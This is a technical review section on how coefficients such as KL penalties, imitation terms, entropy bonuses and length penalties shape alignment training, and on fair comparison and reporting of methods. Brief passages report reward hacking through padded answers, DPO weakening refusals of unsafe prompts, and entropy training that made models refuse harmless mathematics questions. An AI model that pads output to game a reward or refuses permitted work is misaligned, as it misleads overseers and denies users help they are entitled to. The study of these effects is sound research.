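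To choose λ, the team tried a range of values on a 1.3-billion-parameter model. Values of 20 or more restored the performance lost on SQuADv2 and DROP, but the reward fell as λ rose. The team chose 27.8, which worked well at every model size. Labellers' ratings hardly depended on the exact value.

The amount of pretraining text also mattered. With λ held constant and four pretraining examples for every response, the model often became worse at predicting pretraining text during the run. Thirty-two examples per response led to better ratings in preliminary tests but took several times as long, so the team chose eight. Even with the added term, the small model's scores on DROP and SQuADv2 fell from above GPT-3's to slightly below when Ouyang and colleagues doubled the length of training.

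They also tested whether a stronger KL penalty could restore the benchmark scores without the pretraining loss. With λ at zero, they raised β as far as 2, a hundred times its usual value. Scores on the two benchmarks never fully recovered, and the reward dropped sharply. The reference model in these runs was GPT-3 itself, so the failure can't be due to a reference that had already lost the skills. A more likely reason is that the penalty applies only to the training prompts, which came from OpenAI's customers, while pretraining text covers many more topics and formats.

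The KL penalty was still needed with the pretraining term in place. Labellers gave poor ratings to models trained at β = 0 and β = 2, and the best values of β were around 0.01 to 0.02.

Models trained with the pretraining term did worse on TruthfulQA, which asks about common misconceptions, although the labellers' ratings didn't show this decline. The share of true answers was lower with the term in all nine combinations of three model sizes and three kinds of prompt. The share of answers that were both true and informative was lower in seven, and fell from 52 to 29 per cent for the smallest model with the standard prompt. Web text repeats many of these misconceptions, so training the model to predict it may have brought them back. But this comparison has only two values of λ, and the paper doesn't plot truthfulness across the sweep.

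### A likelihood term in DPO

The DPO loss can fall while the preferred response becomes less likely. Suppose a model answers a dangerous request with a polite refusal 60 per cent of the time, a curt refusal 30 per cent and real help 10 per cent. The training pair prefers the polite refusal to the curt one. If training changes these figures to 30, 3 and 67 per cent, the loss falls because the polite refusal is now ten times as likely as the curt one instead of twice as likely, even though the model now helps more often than it refuses.

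An imitation loss on the preferred response penalizes this change. If each response is treated as a single token, the change lowers the DPO loss by 0.08 at β = 0.1 and raises the imitation loss by 0.69, so it increases the total loss when λ is above 0.11. At β = 0.5, the DPO loss falls by 0.32, and λ has to be above 0.47 for the total to increase.

In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) observed this failure in practice. They used DPO to train two chat models to refuse unsafe prompts, using pairs of responses that the models had written. In over 70 per cent of the pairs, both responses were refusals. Training lowered the refusal rate of Llama 3 8B from 74.4 to 33.4 per cent and that of Gemma 2B from 80.5 to 54.8 per cent.

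Adding an imitation term prevented the drop in refusals. Refusals rose further when the model was trained without the term on only the 5 per cent of pairs whose responses were least alike, by a measure based on the model's internal representations. Choosing better pairs therefore improved safety more than adding the loss term did. These rates cover only unsafe prompts, so they don't show whether either change made the model refuse safe prompts more often.

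The best-known ablation measures reasoning instead. Pang, Yuan and colleagues (2024), in *Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization*, had the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model write many solutions to each problem, then paired correct solutions with wrong ones. The table gives accuracy after one round of training:

| Training | GSM8K | ARC-Challenge (science) | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.6% | 77.8% | 12.5% |
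| Imitation of correct solutions | 65.2% | 79.8% | 16.8% |
| DPO | 61.8% | 82.8% | 12.4% |
| DPO with likelihood term, λ = 1 | 73.1% | 84.8% | 17.7% |

On GSM8K, combining DPO with an imitation term clearly beat using either alone. On MATH, imitation alone achieved most of the gain. The probability of correct solutions on GSM8K fell during plain DPO and rose when the imitation term was added, which supports Pang and colleagues' explanation. They tried four values each for λ and β. If they searched only with the combined loss, plain DPO may have been at a disadvantage. They also say it is unclear whether the imitation term would be necessary for responses generated by other models.

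*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that Meta added a weaker version of the term, with λ = 0.2, to keep the desired formatting and stop preferred responses from losing probability. Meta also excluded formatting tokens from the DPO loss for a related purpose, to stabilise training. However, *Building Math Agents with Multi-Turn Iterative Preference Learning* (2024) reports that adding the term lowered performance for agents that solve mathematics problems over several turns.

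*Suan* (2026) is one of the few papers to measure over-refusal alongside these effects. DPO and a safety variant, SafeDPO, made models much less harmful, but they also raised over-refusal and markedly lowered the likelihood of preferred responses. The paper's own loss, which has a different regulariser, avoided that drop and kept over-refusal lower. However, the researchers chose their method's settings through ablations and ran the other methods at published defaults, so tuning could explain some of the difference.

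### Entropy bonuses

Entropy is high when a policy spreads its probability over many possible next tokens and low when it nearly always picks the same one. It usually falls during reinforcement learning, so the policy tries fewer new approaches. An entropy bonus adds λ times the average entropy to the objective.

The useful range of λ can be narrow. In *Rethinking Entropy Regularization in Large Reasoning Models* (2025), a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model trained without an entropy explosion at λ = 0.001, but at 0.005 its entropy exploded at step 40. *HEALing Entropy Collapse* (2026) describes the text resulting from such explosions as disordered and incoherent. A value that works in one run may fail in another because initial entropy depends on the base model, dataset and sampling temperature, as *Revisiting Entropy Regularization* (2025) shows.

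The coefficient on a loss term can change a model's behavior with little effect on test accuracy. In an experiment from *On Entropy Control in LLM-RL Algorithms* (2025), a constant coefficient let entropy rise sharply partway through training, and responses grew longer as the model repeated its reasoning. An adaptive coefficient prevented both effects, but test scores were about the same.

Evidence on honesty is indirect. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) found that GRPO made Llama 3.1 8B more confident in its responses while narrowing the gap in probability between correct and incorrect ones. The model's confidence therefore became a poorer guide to whether it was right. At least one training variant reduced this problem. Poor calibration isn't the same as dishonesty, but a developer who wants a model to express doubt accurately would care about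 both.

The most direct test for safety uses entropy as the entire reward. In *Safety Instincts*, Shen, Zhao and colleagues (2025) noticed that chat models' word choices have lower entropy when they refuse a harmful request than when they comply. They trained models on 15,000 prompts from a safety dataset and rewarded low entropy, without any labels for safe behaviour. The share of jailbreaks that Llama 3.1 8B resisted rose from 84.3 to 99.1 per cent. Rewarding high entropy instead lowered it to 72.1 per cent, and random rewards left it at 85.2 per cent.

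This suggests that an entropy bonus could weaken refusals if a developer applies it to safety prompts. The size of the risk is unknown, because an ordinary bonus is far weaker than a reward consisting only of entropy. The effect also depends on the model already being confident in its refusals. The team reports that continued training sometimes made a model refuse harmless mathematics questions, and warns against minimising entropy too far.

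### Length penalties

A policy trained without a length penalty may earn reward by padding its output. *Zero Reinforcement Learning Towards General Domains* (2025) compared runs with and without the penalty. Without it, the final answers grew rapidly while the reasoning before them stayed about the same length, which the researchers interpret as reward hacking. With it, the reasoning and answers grew together, and the answers were shorter.

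A common length penalty gives a correct answer a reward of 1 − γ × length and a wrong answer 0. At γ = 0.0001 per token, a correct answer of 2,000 tokens gets 0.8, but one of 10,000 tokens gets 0, the same as a wrong answer. *Fast on the Easy, Deep on the Hard* (2025) warns of this effect and reports that a length penalty shortened the responses of a 7-billion-parameter model much more than those of a 1.5-billion-parameter one.

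*Think Dense, Not Long* (2026) notes that simply combining a length penalty with a correctness reward often lowers performance. One possible explanation is that GRPO's standardisation cancels a reward's weight when only that reward varies within a group. If every response in a group is correct, even a tiny value of the penalty's weight, γ, pushes towards shorter answers at full strength. Lowering γ weakens the penalty only in groups that mix right and wrong answers.

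These experiments measure accuracy and length. *Evaluating the Safety and Skill Reasoning of Large Reasoning Models* (2025) describes a rarer design that combines a length penalty with a reward from a safety classifier and asks the model to think for a stated number of tokens, up to 4,000. This can show how safe a model is at different reasoning lengths, but researchers would also have to vary the penalty's coefficient to find out how much it matters.

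### When β and λ restrain the same change

The KL penalty already contains an entropy bonus. Writing *H* for the policy's entropy over whole responses,

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})=-H(\pi)-\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[\log\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\big]$$

A penalty of strength β therefore rewards entropy with weight β, and also rewards responses that the reference model finds likely. If the developer adds a separate entropy bonus of strength λ, the best policy becomes

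$$\pi^*(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)^{\beta/(\beta+\lambda)}\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta+\lambda}\right)$$

In the earlier example, the reference model gives two answers probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and they earn rewards of 0 and 1. The second answer ends up at:

| β | Entropy coefficient, λ | Final probability of the second answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0 | 0.9996 |
| 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.83 |
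| 0 | 0.5 | 0.88 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.45 |

Reporting only β = 0.1 for the second row would make a weak KL penalty look much more restrictive than it is. The last three rows have the same β + λ but different results, because only β pulls the policy back towards the reference model. *Rethinking Entropy Interventions in RLVR* (2025) similarly connects the two terms for individual tokens, describing both as ways of reweighting the same gradient.

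The KL penalty can also act as a length penalty. If the log-ratio averages 0.02 per token, a penalty summed over tokens at β = 0.1 lowers the objective by 0.002 per token, twenty times the γ in the example above. A developer who removes the KL penalty and then sees longer answers can't tell from the added length alone whether the policy is exploiting the reward or just responding to the removal of this per-token penalty.

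When an imitation loss is added to DPO, the balance between the two depends on λ, β and response length. At the start of training, the DPO loss pushes up the log-probability of the preferred response with a gradient of size β/2. An imitation loss averaged over tokens adds λ divided by the response's length. With Pang and colleagues' settings and a 200-token response, these are 0.05 and 0.005. The DPO gradient shrinks as the model learns the pair, and the two are equal once the DPO loss assigns 95 per cent probability to the labelled preference. *Rethinking DPO* (2025) describes the same shift and warns that the imitation term may come to dominate and cause overfitting.

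With other settings, the imitation loss outweighs the DPO loss from the first training step. The DPO baseline in *Reasoning as an Adaptive Defense for Safety* (2025), a paper on training models to reason about safety, used β = 0.01 and an imitation weight of λ = 3. If the code averages the imitation loss over tokens, the initial gradient on the log-probability of a 200-token preferred response is 0.005 from DPO and 0.015 from imitation. In that case, the preferred responses become more likely mainly through imitation, so the baseline's results are a poor guide to DPO without the added term.

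*The Alignment Tax Is Graded* (2026) acknowledges the same difficulty in its study of length-normalised DPO with an imitation term. The preferred responses lost little probability, but the researchers didn't test whether they would have lost more without the term. A run with λ = 0 would test this. Raising β in further runs with λ = 0 would show whether a stronger pull towards the reference model could prevent the loss on its own, which OpenAI tested for InstructGPT.

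## Does the best alignment method change when the coefficients are tuned?

Tuning often changes how alignment methods compare. ASFT and ORPO, two methods that learn from preference pairs, originally had no β in their losses. Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2026) added one in *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur*. With β fixed at 1, a judge model preferred ASFT's summaries to the reference summaries about 44 per cent of the time, and ORPO's about 83 per cent. With the best β for each method, the figures were 87 and 90 per cent, so tuning reduced the gap from 39 points to 3.

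Papers that introduce a method rarely tune competing methods this carefully. *Suan*, for instance, left the other methods at their defaults. Broad comparisons are a better guide, but they treat the coefficients differently. *RLHF Algorithms Ranked* (Spangher, Pasumarthi and colleagues, 2025) searched a small grid of the same size for every algorithm. Gorbatovski's team searched more values for fewer methods. *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* (Li, 2026) fixed the settings in advance.

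| | Spangher and colleagues | Gorbatovski and colleagues | Li |
|---|---|---|---|
| Methods | 16 or 17 (the paper gives both numbers) | 8 | 8, plus a test of 20 forms of DPO |
| Model size (parameters) | 2 billion | 3 to 14 billion | 0.5 to 7 billion |
| Settings tried per method and task | 27 | 7 to 36 with the 8-billion model | 1 |
| Main outcomes | Reward, text overlap, judged win rate | Judged win rate, mathematics | Mathematics |

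### Which differences shrank and which remained

Gorbatovski and colleagues started all eight methods from the same supervised model. Four of the methods, including DPO, have pairwise losses, which depend only on the gap between the scores of the preferred and the rejected response. The other four have pointwise losses, which push the preferred response up and the rejected one down separately, however large the gap already is. The table gives the best results after tuning, with the mathematics column averaged over six benchmarks:

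| Method | Loss | Best β, Llama 8B chat | Summaries, Llama 3B (win rate) | ArenaHard, Llama 8B (win rate) | Mathematics, Qwen 14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | Pairwise | 0.003 | 91.2% | 19.0% | 32.8% |
| IPO | Pairwise | 0.001 | 91.4% | 19.1% | 32.3% |
| SimPO | Pairwise | 1 | 91.6% | 21.5% | 31.5% |
| ORPO | Pairwise | 0.5 | 90.2% | 20.9% | 32.8% |
| APO-Zero | Pointwise | 0.003 | 92.6% | 17.3% | 30.8% |
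| NCA | Pointwise | 0.0003 | 91.8% | 15.1% | 30.8% |
| Cal-DPO | Pointwise | 0.0003 | 91.4% | 15.2% | 31.0% |
| ASFT | Pointwise | 0.1 | 87.2% | 13.5% | 30.8% |

On summaries, seven of the eight methods had win rates within 2.4 points of one another. Each win rate comes from 500 comparisons and has a standard error of about 1.3 points, so most of that spread could be noise. The methods were also hard to tell apart when the team trained the 3-billion-parameter model on general instructions.

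A difference remained with the 8-billion-parameter model, where every pairwise method beat every pointwise method on ArenaHard, a set of difficult chat prompts. Eight methods can be divided into two groups of four in 70 ways, so the probability of a split this clean by chance is 1 in 70 (0.014). Mistral 7B showed the same split. So did the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics, although the weakest pairwise method led the strongest pointwise one by only half a point. In the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, the two groups overlapped.

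No pairwise method was consistently best. SimPO had the highest ArenaHard score with Llama 8B but the lowest mathematics score of the pairwise methods with Qwen 14B. On this evidence, a developer who already uses DPO would gain little by switching to another pairwise method.

Some of the published differences between methods came from the order of training stages. ORPO originally combined preference learning with imitation in a single stage that starts from a pretrained model. Trained this way, ORPO won 14.8 per cent of its comparisons on AlpacaEval 2, while DPO won 23.4 per cent. When Gorbatovski's team gave ORPO a separate supervised stage and dropped the imitation term from its loss, it won 24.1 per cent.

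The best β for DPO ranged from 0.003 to 0.1 across six combinations of model and task, and the usual default of 0.1 was best in only one. With Llama 8B, the best values for the eight methods differed by a factor of more than 3,000, so no shared value could have suited them all. The difference is partly due to some losses averaging over tokens while others sum over them.

The tuning wasn't completely equal across methods. With Llama 8B, the team tried 36 combinations of β and learning rate for NCA, 18 for DPO and only 7 for SimPO, all at a single learning rate. SimPO still had the highest ArenaHard score.

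The range of learning rates is a bigger concern, because DPO and IPO did best with Llama 8B at the highest rate the team tried, while three of the four pointwise methods did best at the lowest. A wider range might have raised the scores of either group, so the size of the remaining gap is uncertain. However, the gap doesn't depend on one lucky setting. When the team averaged the scores from each method's three best settings, every pairwise method still beat every pointwise one on AlpacaEval 2.

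Gorbatovski and colleagues suggest that a pointwise loss wastes some of a model's capacity by continuing to change the scores of pairs the model already ranks correctly, whereas a pairwise loss leaves more capacity for difficult pairs. The model has enough capacity for both on an easy task and too little for either on a very hard one, which would explain why the methods' results differ only on tasks of intermediate difficulty. They support this explanation with experiments on very small networks and a statistical analysis of real data, and leave to future work whether it predicts results in other settings.

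### How large a search is enough?

Spangher and colleagues covered more algorithms with a coarser search. They fine-tuned Gemma models on summarisation, once with a learned reward model and once with a rule-based reward, and on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data. After consulting the methods' designers, they tried three learning rates, three KL coefficients and three values of one algorithm-specific setting for each algorithm. Their top-ranked methods were DPO, IPO, GRPO, REINFORCE (the basic reinforcement learning method from which PPO descends) and imitation of the best of several responses. Their DPO was an online version that collected new preferences during training, so its rank is weak evidence about the usual version.

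The published settings make it possible to count which KL coefficient won for 15 algorithms on three tasks:

| KL coefficient | Times it was best (of 45) |
|---|---|
| 0.05 | 17 |
| 0.1 | 14 |
| 0.3 | 14 |

Only four of the 15 algorithms had the same best coefficient on all three tasks. DPO did best at 0.05 with the rule-based reward and at 0.3 with both learned reward models. DPO's result fits the idea that a policy needs a stronger penalty when its reward is easier to exploit, but the other algorithms don't show a clear pattern. On summarisation, five algorithms did best with a stronger penalty for the learned reward than for the rule-based reward, four with a weaker penalty and six with the same penalty.

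The team concludes that the best KL coefficients tend to be at the low end of the range. The counts barely support this, since each value would win 15 times on average if the choice were random. The almost even spread could mean that each algorithm needs its own coefficient, or that the coefficient made little difference and the best score was due to noise. A reader can't tell which without the scores of the losing settings.

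The list of best settings also conflicts with the description of the search, which gives learning rates of only 10⁻⁷, 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻⁵. In nine of the 45 cases, the best rate is 5 × 10⁻⁷. Either the description is incomplete or some algorithms had extra attempts, in which case the budgets weren't equal.

Errors by the judge blur the final ranking further. A 7-billion-parameter Gemma model compared each trained model with the starting model on 200 prompts, and it was right about 70 per cent of the time. If its errors are equally likely in both directions, a true win rate *p* appears as

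$$0.7p+0.3(1-p)=0.3+0.4p$$

A method that truly wins 80 per cent of comparisons would appear to win 62 per cent, and one that truly wins 70 per cent would appear to win 58 per cent. The difference shrinks from 10 points to 4, which is less than the standard error of a difference between two such win rates, about 5 points. The judge can therefore separate good methods from poor ones, but it can't reliably rank the top five.

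Research outside language modelling gives an idea of how many settings a comparison needs. For *JumpStart Your Policy Learning with Lessons from 160,000 Training Runs*, Omi, Bae and colleagues (2026) trained policies for simulated robots, mazes and Atari games from fixed datasets. They tried about 200 settings for most combinations of algorithm and dataset.

In 92 per cent of these combinations, changing the settings altered the score more than changing the random seed did, or 83 per cent after the team removed outliers. Among the best quarter of settings, the two changes affected the score about equally. A developer who has tried only a few settings therefore learns more from a new setting than from another seed, but repeated seeds become important once the search has found settings that score well.

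How quickly the ranking of algorithms settled depended on the type of task. In continuous control, such as moving a robot's joints, most of the improvement in the best score came within 25 to 50 trials, but the ranking took longer to settle. In the Atari games, where a policy picks from a short list of actions, the ranking mostly settled after 10 to 25 trials, while the best scores kept rising. So a search long enough to find a good policy may be too short to show which algorithm is better.

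These numbers don't transfer directly to alignment training, because a language model starts with most of its abilities and the control searches also varied settings that an alignment team usually doesn't change, such as network size. Still, 27 settings per algorithm is near the bottom of the range that Omi and colleagues recommend as a practical compromise, and a single setting is far below it.

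The choice of tasks also affects the ranking. Omi and colleagues drew random sets of 10 to 15 datasets from their 57 continuous-control datasets, and an algorithm other than the overall winner came first in about 20 to 25 per cent of the sets. Spangher and colleagues used only three tasks, so their ranking may also depend on which tasks they chose.

### One setting for every method

Li trained Qwen 2.5 models in about 240 runs, using the same code and learning rate for every method. One experiment compared DPO with 19 variants on a 1.5-billion-parameter model, using five seeds per method. No variant scored significantly higher than DPO on GSM8K, and Li advises developers to keep using DPO.

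The lack of a significant difference is weaker evidence of equality than it seems. ORPO's average was 4.1 points higher than DPO's, with a p-value of 0.013, but the threshold for significance was 0.0026 because Li made 19 comparisons. Given the spread among the runs, ORPO would have needed a lead of about 6 points to reach significance. The experiment could detect a large improvement over DPO but would usually miss a moderate one.

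Li ran each form of DPO five times, for a total of 100 runs. The same number of runs could have tested each form once at five different settings, which would have been more useful if language models behave at all like the control policies in the 160,000-run study.

The only significant difference was for SimPO, which scored 11.5 points lower than DPO. Li describes the settings of the 20 variants as published defaults, but the appendix lists β = 0.1 and a margin γ of 0.5 for SimPO, whose designers mostly used a β between 2 and 2.5.

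The ratio γ/β matters most. It is the lead in log-probability per token that the loss requires of the preferred response over the rejected one. Gorbatovski and colleagues used a ratio of 0.5, following the designers' recommendation, while Li used 5. To meet Li's ratio, the model has to make the preferred response about 148 (e⁵) times as likely per token as the rejected one. Even if the model gave every token of the preferred response a probability of 1, the tokens of the rejected response would need a typical probability below 0.7 per cent.

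The loss therefore goes on pushing responses apart long after the model has learned to rank them. The weight of a pair in the gradient, leaving out a constant factor, is

$$1-\sigma(\beta\Delta-\gamma)$$

where Δ is the current lead per token. The table shows how much of its initial weight a pair keeps as the lead grows from zero:

| Lead per token, Δ | β = 2, γ = 1 | β = 0.1, γ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
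| 0 | 100% | 100% |
| 0.5 | 68% | 98% |
| 2 | 6% | 92% |

SimPO has no reference model to limit how far the policy moves, so constant pressure to separate preferred and rejected responses could easily have damaged the small model. Li's result is therefore weak evidence of how well SimPO works at its normal settings. A run with those settings is needed to find out how much of the 11.5-point deficit they would remove.

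Li's main finding is that the ranking reverses with model size. SimPO was the worst of five methods at 1.5 billion parameters and the best at 7 billion. These are the GSM8K scores:

| Method | 1.5B, strict marking | 7B, strict marking | 7B, lenient marking |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 54.4% | 76.4% | 80.3% |
| DPO | 49.1% | 83.9% | 85.0% |
| IPO | 52.2% | 81.4% | 83.1% |
| KTO | 51.2% | 80.2% | 82.5% |
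| SimPO | 38.7% | 85.8% | 81.0% |

Strict marking accepts an answer only in the expected format, while lenient marking looks for the number anywhere in the response. At 7 billion parameters, SimPO comes first under strict marking but fourth under lenient marking, 4 points behind DPO. Li acknowledges that formatting contributes to the reversal and attributes SimPO's score under strict marking to well-formatted answers.

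The 7-billion-parameter ranking also rests on effectively one run per method. Because of a software error, changing the seed didn't reorder the training data, so repeated runs gave identical models. Li found and reported the error, then repeated the runs at 1.5 billion parameters and some at 3 billion, but none at 7 billion. At 1.5 billion, the correction lowered SimPO's average from 43.4 to 38.7 per cent and DPO's from 51.2 to 49.1. Both drops are larger than SimPO's 2-point lead over DPO at 7 billion.

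The same fixed settings seem to have harmed the 3-billion-parameter model. Under lenient marking, it solved 63 per cent of the problems before training and 41 to 44 per cent after SFT, DPO or SimPO. A developer who saw this drop would normally change the learning rate, the data or the number of passes before comparing the methods.

Gorbatovski and colleagues also tested mathematics with the same model family. SimPO's best β was 20 for both Qwen sizes, two hundred times Li's value and the highest they tried. Even with that setting, SimPO scored 78.9 per cent on GSM8K with the 7-billion-parameter model, against 83.0 for DPO. They started from the pretrained model and Li from the instruction-tuned one, so their scores aren't directly comparable with Li's. Still, the result suggests that Li's settings don't entirely explain SimPO's weakness in mathematics.

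### Why identical settings are not equal treatment

Even when every method uses the same coefficient, the value chosen can decide which method scores highest. Suppose methods A and B both reach a best score of 60, A at β = 0.01 and B at β = 10. Each loses 5 points when β is a factor of ten from its best value and 20 points when it is a factor of a hundred away. Method A then leads by 55 to 40 at β = 0.1 and trails by the same margin at β = 1.

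| Shared β | Method A | Method B |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 60 | 15 |
| 0.1 | 55 | 40 |
| 1 | 40 | 55 |
| 10 | 15 | 60 |

A researcher who sets β to 0.1 for both methods will report that A is better by 15 points, and one who sets it to 1 will report the opposite. Running more seeds would make each researcher more confident without resolving the disagreement. The same problem affects learning rates, since with Llama 8B, DPO and the pointwise methods differ in whether a higher or lower rate works better.

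Li argues that using default settings reflects what practitioners do and avoids an enormous number of runs. This is reasonable for finding which method works best without tuning, but each method should then have its own recommended settings. Using the same β for every method does not test them at their defaults or at their best.

The bias can also work against a new method. *KL-Regularised Q-Learning* introduces an algorithm called KLQ and tests it with settings from a library, where others had already tuned them for PPO. KLQ still matched PPO's reward, and the researchers reasonably expect that it would improve with its own tuning.

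### Equal budgets, whole curves and equal divergence

**Equal tuning budgets.** The simplest remedy is to give every method the same number of attempts or the same amount of compute. The same number of attempts explores less of what matters for PPO than for DPO, because PPO has an additional network and several settings that DPO lacks. Equal compute favors methods that need less compute per run, because they get more attempts.

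Reporting the best attempt also favors methods with a larger search, even when the settings make no difference. If scores vary by chance with a standard deviation of 2 points, the best of 7 runs will be about 2.7 points above the average, and the best of 36 about 4.2. The method with the larger search would then appear 1.5 points better only because it had more runs. The remedy is to choose a setting first, train it again with new seeds and report only the new runs. For control tasks, Omi and colleagues found that averaging the scores of the best quarter of each algorithm's settings takes less compute and gives nearly the same ranking as separately seeded runs.

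Researchers can instead vary the coefficient β for each method and plot all the results. The better method earns more reward at the same divergence from the reference model, so the comparison doesn't depend on a single β. PPO and KLQ have nearly identical curves on summarisation and dialogue, which suggests that choosing between them matters less than choosing the coefficient.

When GPT-4o mini compared the two algorithms' responses, it preferred KLQ's at every coefficient tested on both tasks. Each comparison used only 32 prompts, so a single win rate has a standard error of about 9 percentage points. The consistency across coefficients is better evidence than any single win rate, though the results aren't fully independent because the prompts were the same each time. If the preference is real, KLQ's responses have some quality that the reward model didn't score and the curve therefore doesn't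 show.

Gorbatovski and colleagues also plotted quality against divergence for their eight methods. With Llama 8B, the pairwise methods reached higher win rates, although the confidence intervals overlapped. The curves are useful alongside their comparison of best scores, in which a method could win simply by moving the model further from its starting point.

**Matched divergence.** Comparing methods at one point on the curve takes less compute than comparing them along all of it. In *Inference-Aware Meta-Alignment of LLMs via Non-Linear GRPO*, Takakura, Wachi and colleagues (2026) set the target divergence to 0.1 for every run and let a controller adjust β during training. They say they did this instead of fixing β to make comparisons fair between methods and between different weights on helpfulness and harmlessness.

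The method trains a model to be used by generating several responses and having a reward model pick the best. The training is meant to produce varied responses, so that some will suit a user who values helpfulness and others a user who values harmlessness. The experiments compared it with ordinary training on the weighted sum of the helpfulness and harmlessness rewards, using a 7-billion-parameter Alpaca model.

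When each model wrote one response, the new method was no better than ordinary training. When each wrote four and the reward model chose among them, the new method achieved a better trade-off between helpfulness and harmlessness. The target divergence was the same, so the improvement probably didn't come from one policy moving further during training. A ranking of methods can therefore also depend on how people use the finished model.

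Matching methods at one divergence can't replace comparing them along the whole curve, because a method that wins at a small divergence may lose at a large one. The unit also matters, since 0.1 nats for a whole response allows very little change, whereas 0.1 nats per token adds up to 20 nats over 200 tokens. Even when the divergence is matched, the learning rate and the length of training still need tuning for each method.

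### Methods that promise less tuning

Some newer methods set a coefficient automatically for each training example. If this worked, it would make methods much easier to compare fairly. *Intrinsic Mutual Information as a Modulator for Preference Optimization* (Liao, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) presents one such method, RMiPO, which adapts SimPO's margin to each preference pair.

RMiPO first measures how much more likely the model finds a response when it sees the prompt than when it doesn't. This is the pointwise mutual information between the two. A stock phrase such as "That's a great question" scores low because it is likely after almost any prompt. If *m* is the preferred response's score minus the rejected one's, the margin is

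$$\gamma=\gamma_{\min}+(\gamma_{\max}-\gamma_{\min})\,\exp\!\big(-\max(0,m)\big)$$

With limits of 0.5 and 1.5, for example, a pair with *m* = 0 gets the full margin of 1.5, and a pair with *m* = 3 gets 0.55, so training concentrates on pairs whose two responses the model can't yet tell apart.

The developer chooses γ_min, γ_max and β instead of γ and β, so the number of coefficients rises from SimPO's two to three. The method could still save work if results depended less on these three than on SimPO's two, which a sweep over all three would show.

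Liao and colleagues argue that γ is the important coefficient because β only rescales the gradient and doesn't change where training settles. Their gradient formula contradicts this, since β also appears inside the sigmoid σ. A pair's weight falls to one half when the preferred response leads the rejected one by γ/β. With γ = 1, that lead is 0.5 at β = 2 and 10 at β = 0.1. Changing β therefore changes which pairs the model continues to learn from.

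The reported reduction in training cost, more than 15 per cent, applies to a training run and excludes the search for good settings. Much of it probably comes from not using a reference model, since SimPO already trains about 20 per cent faster than DPO for that reason.

In their sensitivity tests with Mistral 7B, DPO did fairly well at β = 0.01 on MT-Bench, a test of multi-turn conversation, but much worse at the other values tried, sometimes worse than the model before preference training. Training curves and validation results on similar data looked much the same across the settings, so a developer who chose β by validation loss would have had little warning of the poor MT-Bench results.

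Li's experiment includes another adaptive method, BetaDPO, which changes β during training. It averaged 45.8 per cent on GSM8K, against 49.8 for plain DPO, but the difference isn't significant. Its standard deviation across seeds was 4.3 points, nearly twice DPO's, and Li describes its training as extremely unstable. BetaDPO might have done better with tuning, but it is meant to reduce the need for tuning, so it should work without it.

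A convincing test of whether a new method needs no tuning would fix its settings once, use them on several models and datasets, and compare the results with DPO tuned separately for each combination. Beating DPO at a single default β isn't enough, because DPO's best β varied more than thirtyfold across the combinations Gorbatovski and colleagues tested.

### Win rates, accuracy and safety

The evidence that tuning changes rankings concerns accuracy, reward and judged win rates. Neither Li nor Gorbatovski's team reports how often their models carried out harmful requests or refused harmless ones. Spangher and colleagues trained on harmlessness data, but the reward and the judge's verdict each combined helpfulness and harmlessness in one number. An algorithm could therefore win by becoming more helpful but less safe, or by refusing more.

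Takakura and colleagues come closest to comparing safety because they scored helpfulness and harmlessness separately at the same target divergence. They used reward models for these scores and larger versions of those models as the final judge, so a higher harmlessness score could still reflect more refusals.

General benchmarks are a poor substitute for these measurements. Li compared six methods on 1.5-billion-parameter models: five preference and imitation methods and one reinforcement learning method. Their scores differed by 19 points on GSM8K, the task they were trained for, but by only half a point on average across three tests of science questions and common sense. A ranking on one kind of task therefore gives little reason to expect the same ranking on another, including refusals.

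Tuning for win rate could even make safety worse. The best β for DPO with Llama 8B was 0.003, about a thirtieth of the default. At that value, the loss assigns 90 per cent probability to the labelled preference when the gap between the two log-ratios is about 730, compared with 22 at β = 0.1. The loss therefore allows the policy to move much further from the reference model. That model may already refuse dangerous requests, and the extra movement might weaken those refusals or leave them intact.

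## Do reporting rules allow a fair comparison of alignment methods?

A researcher can follow every rule of the main conferences and still compare a carefully tuned new method with untuned DPO. The conferences ask authors to describe how they chose their settings, but not to tune every method equally. Companies that release models have even more freedom, since neither the best-known transparency ranking nor EU law clearly requires them to publish any coefficients.

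### What conferences ask of authors

NeurIPS (2026), a leading machine learning conference, rejects papers submitted without its checklist. One question on the checklist covers the details a reader needs to understand the results, including "hyperparameters, how they were chosen, type of optimizer". Hyperparameters are the settings a developer fixes for a training run, so they include objective-mixing coefficients.

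NeurIPS also asks authors to state which kind of variation their error bars capture, and whether the whole project used more computing power than the reported experiments, for instance in failed or preliminary runs. A large gap suggests a long search, but it doesn't show which method benefited.

ACL Rolling Review, which runs peer review for the main conferences on natural language processing (NLP), asks authors to report the results of all their tuning runs, "even if they were stopped early or didn't lead to your best results". It also asks them to name the dataset they used to choose the settings, which normally shouldn't be the one they report results on. Yuan and colleagues didn't meet this second standard, because they chose λ by its score on AlpacaEval 2.0 and then reported their gain on the same benchmark.

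Neither checklist includes a question about whether the competing methods had the same tuning budget. A template in *Hyperparameters in Reinforcement Learning and How To Tune Them* (2023) does, and authors who answer no have to explain why. The template also separates the random seeds used for tuning from those used for the final results.

| What authors should report | NeurIPS | ACL Rolling Review | Reinforcement learning template |
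|---|---|---|---|
| How they chose the settings | Yes | Yes, with the results of the search | Yes, with the range searched |
| Data used for the choice | Not explicitly | Yes | Yes |
| Variation between runs | Error bars of a stated kind | Single run, average or maximum | Separate seeds for tuning and testing |
| Same budget for every method | No | No | Yes, or a reason |

Both conferences allow authors to answer no. NeurIPS gives the example of authors who leave out error bars because the extra runs would take too much computation, and it doesn't generally reject papers for answering no. This flexibility is reasonable, because a strict rule would exclude groups that can afford only one large training run. But it means an accepted paper may lack the information a reader needs to judge the comparison.

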